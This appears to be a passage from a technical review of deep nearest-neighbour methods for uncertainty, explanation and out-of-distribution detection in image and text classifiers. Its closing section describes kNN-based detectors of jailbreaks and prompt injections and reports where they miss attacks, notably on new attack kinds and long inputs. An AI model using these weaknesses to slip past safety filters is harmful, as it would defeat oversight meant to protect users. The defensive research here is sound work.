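Each research group found its own method to be the best or among the best. Dziedzic and colleagues compared p-DkNN with an earlier version of JTLA, again without the hull check. For unfamiliar images, p-DkNN matched JTLA on MNIST. On SVHN, it matched DkNN, and both were clearly better than JTLA and Trust Score. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly worse than both JTLA and DkNN. Against PGD attacks on MNIST and SVHN, p-DkNN was the best of the methods not trained on anomalies. Against PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, it matched JTLA.

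The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because Raghuram and colleagues did not use SVHN as the familiar dataset when they found that JTLA was better than DkNN on unfamiliar images. Together, the results suggest that no replacement for the vote is reliably better across datasets. JTLA is a good choice where the mix of labels is informative, and a distance check is a good choice where outliers are far from the familiar data. Neither group tested JTLA's label statistic together with a distance check, although each would compensate for the other's main weakness.

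### Layerwise tests since 2025

Recent work has focused on which layers to use and how to combine them. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that combining layers can improve detection, but that the best combination differs between datasets. According to *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), it also depends on the type of unfamiliar image, with early layers promising for corrupted versions of familiar images. Some layers even scored unfamiliar images as more typical than familiar ones. In a test on medical images, *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) found that adding layers kept improving one model but eventually made another worse. These results make it hard to justify either DkNN's equal weights for all layers or any fixed set of weights chosen on one dataset.

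*Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports AUROC gains of up to 4.41% from using several layers without further training. Other methods avoid combining separate scores. *MM++* criticises earlier multi-layer detectors for adding scores as if the layers were independent, which Fisher's method also assumes. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) likewise uses one joint model for the representations from early to late layers.

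Two later methods use the order of the layers, which DkNN's sum discards. The tool in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* computes an image's prediction depth, the number of layers after which the nearest-neighbour predictions always match the network's final answer. Capelli and colleagues use clusters instead of neighbours to estimate class probabilities at each layer. They arrange these probabilities in a map with one column per layer and compare it with the typical map for the predicted class. For the image transformer, this gave an AUROC of 87% against PGD, compared with 55% for softmax confidence, though the attacks did not target the detector. The gain was smaller on unfamiliar images, where AUROC rose from 84% to 88% for places and did not improve for house numbers.

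*DANCE* (Feng, Reich and colleagues, 2026) tested a one-layer version of DkNN for a different purpose, producing small prediction sets. Its method replaces the vote count with the rank at which a label first appears among the neighbours. If the nearest neighbours are cat, cat, fox and dog, in that order, the ranks are 1 for "cat", 3 for "fox" and 4 for "dog", and a cutoff of 3 gives the set {cat, fox}. A second score, based on how similar the neighbours are, can remove further labels.

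With a target coverage of 95%, the resulting sets averaged 4.96 labels over 11 image datasets, compared with 7.50 for DkNN. Actual coverage was similar, at 96.3% and 96.7% respectively. DkNN's coverage was slightly more even across classes, deviating from the target by an average of 5.27 percentage points per class, against 5.36. The vote count therefore gave valid but unnecessarily large sets. Both methods searched for neighbours among the calibration examples themselves, which strictly speaking invalidates the guarantee, but Feng and colleagues got closely matching results for their own method when they used separate examples for the neighbour search and calibration.

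Two detectors for language models use voting again, but with different labels. *SALLIE* (2026) stores the representations of harmless and malicious prompts, computes the share of malicious examples among a new prompt's neighbours at each layer, and averages it over a range of layers, such as the middle half. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes a filter for off-topic prompts that gives more weight to closer neighbours and to layers that better separate on-topic from off-topic prompts. Both reference sets include examples of what the detector should reject, so a unanimous vote can itself be a reason to flag a prompt. Like the Mahalanobis detector, both systems may miss a new kind of attack that does not resemble the stored ones.

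## Deep nearest neighbours for text

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, applied DkNN to text the same year Papernot and McDaniel introduced it. To estimate how much each word in a sentence contributes to a prediction, they counted the neighbours at every layer that shared the predicted label, then removed one word at a time and measured how far the count fell.

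### Fixed-size vectors and conformity

A nearest-neighbour search needs vectors of equal length, but sentences vary in length. A recurrent network (an LSTM) updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each word. Wallace and colleagues used the final state as the vector, since it has the same size for every sentence. For a convolutional network (CNN), they used the output of max pooling. Each filter covers three, four or five consecutive words at a time, and max pooling keeps only its strongest response, so the output always has one number per filter.

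For most tasks, the recurrent network provided five representations and the convolutional network four, giving 375 and 300 votes respectively with k = 75. Wallace and colleagues replaced the approximate search of 2018 with a slower but exact search using a k-d tree, which splits the stored vectors along one coordinate at a time and skips regions too far away to contain a neighbour. They report that the results depended little on k.

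They also replaced credibility with conformity, the share of neighbours that carry the predicted label. If $V_{\hat{y}}$ of the $lk$ votes are for the predicted label, then

$$\text{conformity} = \frac{V_{\hat{y}}}{lk} = 1 - \frac{\alpha(x, \hat{y})}{lk}$$

Conformity needs no calibration set, so a value of 0.8 means only that 80% of the neighbours agree with the prediction. Wallace and colleagues also describe labelling each stored example with the network's prediction, whereas the image version used the dataset's labels. Under that description, conformity measures how often the network predicts the same class for similar training sentences, even if that class is wrong for them.

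The neighbour vote was about as accurate as softmax:

| Task | LSTM | LSTM with DkNN | CNN | CNN with DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment of film reviews) | 86.7% | 86.6% | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| CR (sentiment of customer reviews) | 82.7% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| TREC (topics of questions) | 91.5% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| MPQA (positive or negative opinions) | 88.9% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 88.7% |
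| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 94.8% | 94.9% | 93.5% | 93.1% |

DkNN did worse in seven of the ten comparisons, but never by more than 0.4 points. On SNLI, a larger dataset of sentence pairs, the recurrent network scored 81.2% with softmax and 81.0% with DkNN.

### Leaving out one word at a time

Leave-one-out defines a word's importance as the drop in the score of the predicted label $y$ when that word is missing:

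$$g(w_i) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without its $i$-th word, and the score $f$ is usually softmax confidence. Wallace and colleagues objected that networks can be very confident about meaningless fragments of text, so softmax confidence may not show whether the informative words are still there. They used conformity instead.

Suppose the recurrent network classifies "A terribly funny film" as positive. All the numbers in this table are invented:

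| Text | Softmax confidence in "positive" | Importance of missing word | Positive votes out of 375 | Conformity | Importance of missing word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 0.90 | – | 360 | 0.960 | – |
| Without "a" | 0.88 | 0.02 | 360 | 0.960 | 0 |
| Without "terribly" | 0.97 | −0.07 | 360 | 0.960 | 0 |
| Without "funny" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 90 | 0.240 | 0.720 |
| Without "film" | 0.84 | 0.06 | 357 | 0.952 | 0.008 |

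To compare sentences, Wallace and colleagues divide each word's importance by the total for the sentence and highlight words whose share is above 0.05 or below −0.05. The softmax importances add up to 0.61, which gives shares of 0.03 for "a", −0.11 for "terribly", 0.98 for "funny" and 0.10 for "film", so every word except "a" is highlighted. With conformity, only "funny" is highlighted, with a share of 0.99.

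### Fewer highlighted words

SST test sentences average 20.23 words. Conformity leave-one-out highlighted an average of 3.65 words per sentence, compared with 5.79 for softmax leave-one-out. A third method, which uses the gradient of the network's output to estimate the effect of removing a word, highlighted 5.32. The extra words highlighted by the other two methods were often irrelevant to the sentiment, such as "fiction" in a sentence praising an intelligent fiction.

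A method that picked one word at random would have the lowest count, so a low count alone does not make a method good. A vote also tends to change little when a representation moves slightly, because most of the neighbours' labels stay the same. This removes noise, but it could also hide real but weak influences.

Wallace and colleagues tested one kind of error more directly. They took positive SST sentences that contained "great", replaced that word with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive", and put "terribly" in front. This gave 66 sentences in which "terribly" strengthens the praise. They then ranked the words in each sentence from most negative to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.1 with the slope method and 1.68 with softmax leave-one-out, so both nearly always ranked it as the most negative word. With conformity, its average rank was 7.9.

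People would agree with conformity here, but the other explanations may still be right. If removing "terribly" raises the softmax classifier's confidence in "positive", that classifier treats the word as negative, and an accurate explanation should show this. Conformity explains a different classifier, the neighbour vote. The test therefore suggests that the vote handles "terribly" more sensibly than softmax does, at least in this construction, but it does not show that conformity explains the softmax classifier better.

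### Known shortcuts in SNLI

Each SNLI example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The classifier decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" class). Earlier studies had found that some words in the hypothesis predict the label. Contradictions often contain "nobody" or "sleeping", and classifiers given only the hypothesis are much more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

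Wallace and colleagues took the five strongest of these artefact words for each class and ranked every word in the hypotheses by importance, with 1 as the most important. The figures below are averages over the five words:

| Class | Artefact words | Mean rank with conformity | Mean rank with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, least, instrument, outside, animal | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Neutral | tall, first, competition, sad, favorite | 1.73 | 3.37 |
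| Contradiction | nobody, sleeping, no, tv, cat | 1.70 | 3.29 |

Conformity ranked 14 of the 15 words higher than softmax did. The exception was "nobody", which both methods ranked first every time. In one example, the premise described a man in a blue shirt and the hypothesis described him in a black one. The classifier wrongly predicted "entailment", and conformity attributed the error mainly to "wearing".

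This is useful for finding shortcuts, but the ranks are right only if the network depends on these words, which the study did not check independently. The SNLI version of DkNN also used only the two fully connected layers after the network had combined both sentences, so the result provides little evidence about how early and late layers compare.

### When several words say the same thing

Conformity sometimes assigns no importance to any word. Wallace and colleagues saw this in redundant sentences, such as a film review that praises the film in four ways.

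If any three of the adjectives in "A funny, warm, clever and moving film" are enough to make all 375 neighbours positive, removing one adjective changes no votes. All four then have an importance of 0, although together they determine the prediction. Dividing by the total doesn't help, because the total is 0 too.

Softmax confidence still changes a little. If each adjective adds 2 to the gap between the two class scores, the confidence is 0.9997 with all four and 0.9975 with three. This small drop is the same for each adjective, so dividing by the total drop gives each a quarter of the importance. Wallace and colleagues accordingly describe their method as more precise than softmax leave-one-out but more likely to miss relevant words. Removing groups of words could reveal the missing ones, but a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs and 4,845 groups of four to test.

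### Why calibration did not help

Wallace and colleagues also tried conformal calibration, as in the image version, and found that it did not improve the explanations. This is unsurprising, because calibration only rescales the vote count. If removing one word loses more votes than removing another, calibration may make the two words tie in importance, but it can't reverse their order. It can still change which words pass the highlighting threshold.

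Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident networks, divides all the class scores by a constant before softmax. With two classes, as in SST, it never reverses the importance ranking of any two words either. Wallace and colleagues tested it and again saw no improvement.

Papernot and McDaniel had shown neighbouring training images as explanations of predictions, but Wallace and colleagues also found no training sentences for SST or SNLI that made sense to people as explanations. The useful output of DkNN on text was the change in the neighbours' vote.

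They nevertheless describe conformity as a better measure of uncertainty for noisy and adversarial inputs. They did not test adversarial or out-of-distribution text, so this claim depends on the image work, where stronger attacks later fooled DkNN. The argument for images also assumes that the change to the input is too small to alter the picture's meaning. Text has no exact counterpart to such a change, since replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

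### Neighbours as explanations in transformers

Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most text classifiers. At each layer, a transformer computes a vector for every token (a word or part of a word). Later studies have searched for neighbours at several layers or used conformal calibration, but none of those described here combines the two as DkNN did.

In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) classified text with two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa. They searched for neighbours only at the last layer, which worked better than the other layers they tried, and did not use conformal credibility. They represented each sentence pair by the vector of a marker at its start. Closer neighbours had more weight in the vote, and the vote replaced the network's prediction only when softmax confidence was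 below a threshold.

Accuracy rose most on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models. RoBERTa improved from 44.4% to 47.9% and BERT from 47.2% to 48.5%. The gains on SNLI were at most 0.5 points. HANS tests whether a model relies on superficial overlap between two sentences. On this test, BERT improved on some of the harder "not entailment" examples, but its overall accuracy stayed at 52.4%, so it must have lost about as much on the "entailment" examples.

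Rajani and colleagues found neighbours more informative than Wallace and colleagues had. In one case, BERT wrongly predicted a contradiction, and the neighbours were mostly contradictions that mentioned colours. A separate method for finding influential words confirmed that BERT was relying on the colours. Neighbours also revealed a shortcut in a version of SNLI with extra examples designed to remove such cues. "Not" had become more common in that version, and BERT's accuracy on entailments containing a negation fell by 10%. Rajani and colleagues may have found neighbours more informative because they looked for a pattern shared by several neighbours of an error, so no single neighbour had to explain the prediction.

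They also tested whether the network depends on the examples that the search returns. They removed the 10% of 1,666 training examples that appeared most often as neighbours and retrained BERT from scratch. Performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after removing the same number of random examples. The similar experiment on images lacked this random control. The result shows that frequently retrieved examples matter to the model as a whole, but not that a given prediction depends on its own neighbours.

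Rajani and colleagues also used nearest neighbours to find wrong labels. They deliberately mislabelled 10% of the training examples, then flagged examples where BERT's prediction differed from the label of the nearest training example. This recovered 73% of the wrong labels, and 84% of the flagged examples were mislabelled. Finding as many by checking the examples with the highest training loss first would require going through about 65% of the data.

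There is little evidence on whether neighbours help people. In a small user study, *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* (2021) asked participants to predict BERT's answers on 125 sentence-pair problems. They predicted 58.7 correctly on average, and 61.4 when the neighbours came from a set of simpler sentences that each tested one phenomenon. Guessing among three labels would get about 42 right. The improvement is small compared with the spread of 6.8 in both conditions, and neighbours may not have caused it, because participants could also use highlighted words.

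*Task-Specific Embeddings for Ante-Hoc Explainable Text Classification* (2022) classifies a text by the majority vote of its nearest neighbours. The neighbours explain the prediction by construction, because their labels determine it, but a person may still not understand why those texts count as similar.

### Conformal text classifiers

Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, use conformal calibration with neighbours at a single layer. Their method, CONFIDE, uses Gammerman and Vovk's ratio of same-class to other-class distances instead of counting votes. It converts this ratio into a p-value with the add-one correction and reports credibility and confidence as DkNN does.

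A grid search chose the layer, k and other settings separately for each model and task. Middle layers often worked best, whereas Rajani and colleagues preferred the last one. With BERT-tiny, a two-layer model, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 81.6% on a question-answering task (QNLI) and from 81.2% to 85.7% on recognising duplicate questions (QQP). Gains with larger models were usually below 1.5 points, and the accuracy of RoBERTa-base on MultiRC, a reading task, fell from 74.7% to 43.0%. Because the search had so many settings to choose from, some of the small gains may be due to chance.

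Credibility was a poor indicator of errors on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. BERT-tiny with CONFIDE answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose correct answer was "false", so it was right on only 26.8% of them. Average credibility on these questions was 0.576, only slightly lower than the 0.645 on questions whose correct answer was "true". The two classes had similar representations, so wrong answers had plenty of support in the training data.

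Coverage was also uneven across classes. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, the prediction sets never included the label "unacceptable" for unacceptable sentences once the permitted error rate exceeded 25%. Calibrating each class separately reduced such imbalances, but some classes still fell short of the target coverage.

Vellore and Jha attribute this partly to ambiguous labels, but ambiguity alone can only make the prediction sets larger, not break a conformal guarantee. The remaining shortfall must come from differences between the calibration and test data, or from classes with too few examples to measure coverage reliably. The second explanation is plausible for CommitmentBank, where coverage of the "neutral" class stayed below 50%, because the dataset has only about 250 training examples.

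CONFIDE shows the nearest examples for and against each label. In one BoolQ case, both groups were at distances of 0.16 to 0.17, credibility was 0.379 and the prediction set contained both answers, so a user could see that the model had no basis for choosing between them. But Vellore and Jha concede that neighbours in text can be less intuitive than similar images, since they may share only a topic or a logical structure.

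Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, use all layers and conformal calibration, but no neighbours, for language models that generate answers. At each layer, they compare the probability of the answer's tokens with and without the question. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.5 with the question and 0.05 without it, that layer contributes ln(0.5/0.05) = 2.3. They add up the layers' contributions, rescale the sum, and average it with the share of sampled responses that gave the same answer.

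The main test used one academic subject for calibration and another for testing. Averaged over five models, the share of prediction sets without a correct answer fell from 14.4% with an earlier conformal method to 11.9% with the layerwise method, and the average set shrank from 2.17 answers to 1.80. The gains were much smaller when calibration and test questions came from the same medical dataset. For one model, the share without a correct answer fell from 23.2% to 22.6%, and the average set size from 1.70 to 1.63. The layers therefore seem most useful when the subject changes, which is also when exchangeability fails and the conformal guarantee no longer applies.

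### Detecting harmful prompts

The current methods most similar to DkNN's layerwise vote are detectors of malicious prompts to language models. *SALLIE* detects jailbreaks, which try to get a model to ignore its safety training, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in other material. It uses nearest neighbours at several layers, but without conformal calibration. Its reference set has about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples, and at each layer it compares prompts by the representation of their last token.

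The threshold came from more than 15,000 harmless and 5,000 malicious validation examples. It had to keep false alarms at or below 0.1% while missing as few attacks as possible. On new test data, the results for text were as follows:

| Model | False alarms | Missed jailbreaks | Missed injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 6% | 20% | 25% |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.5% | 39% | 32% |
| SmolVLM2 | 0.2% | 30% | 76% |

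With Gemma-3, false alarms were 60 times the limit, and most came from two sources of harmless text. The validation set was large, so a change in the kind of input is a more likely cause than chance. Formal conformal calibration would have had the same problem, because its bound also depends on new harmless prompts resembling the calibration examples.

kNNGuard, which also combines layerwise neighbours without conformal calibration, needs far fewer examples. It stores 50 allowed and 50 forbidden prompts and finds 13 neighbours at each of nine layers. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* tested how well this works on longer inputs, with two small language models. One task was to detect harmful content, the other to detect answers that a given passage does not support. These are the AUROCs of the layerwise vote:

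| Task | Model | Up to 256 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Qwen3.5-4B | 77.7% | 58.7% |
| Harmful content | Gemma-4-E4B | 70.6% | 52.1% |
| Unsupported answers | Qwen3.5-4B | 99.5% | 59.8% |
| Unsupported answers | Gemma-4-E4B | 99.2% | 51.3% |

The stored examples were all short, and the representation of the last token shifts as a text gets longer, so long texts were far from every stored example. In the second task, the average distance to the 13 neighbours rose from about 0.7 to about 0.85. kNNGuard gives closer neighbours more weight but divides by the total weight, so its score does not change if all the distances grow by the same factor. Like DkNN's plain vote, the score cannot show that an input is far from every stored example.

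For harmful content, adding a separate set of long examples raised the average AUROC on long texts from 55.4% to 72.2%. Scoring the text at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it further, to 82.8%. For unsupported answers, the long examples raised the average only slightly, from 55.6% to 60.7%, and the extra scoring positions lowered it to 56.2%. In that task the answer comes at the end, after the passage, so the representations at earlier positions contain no information about it.
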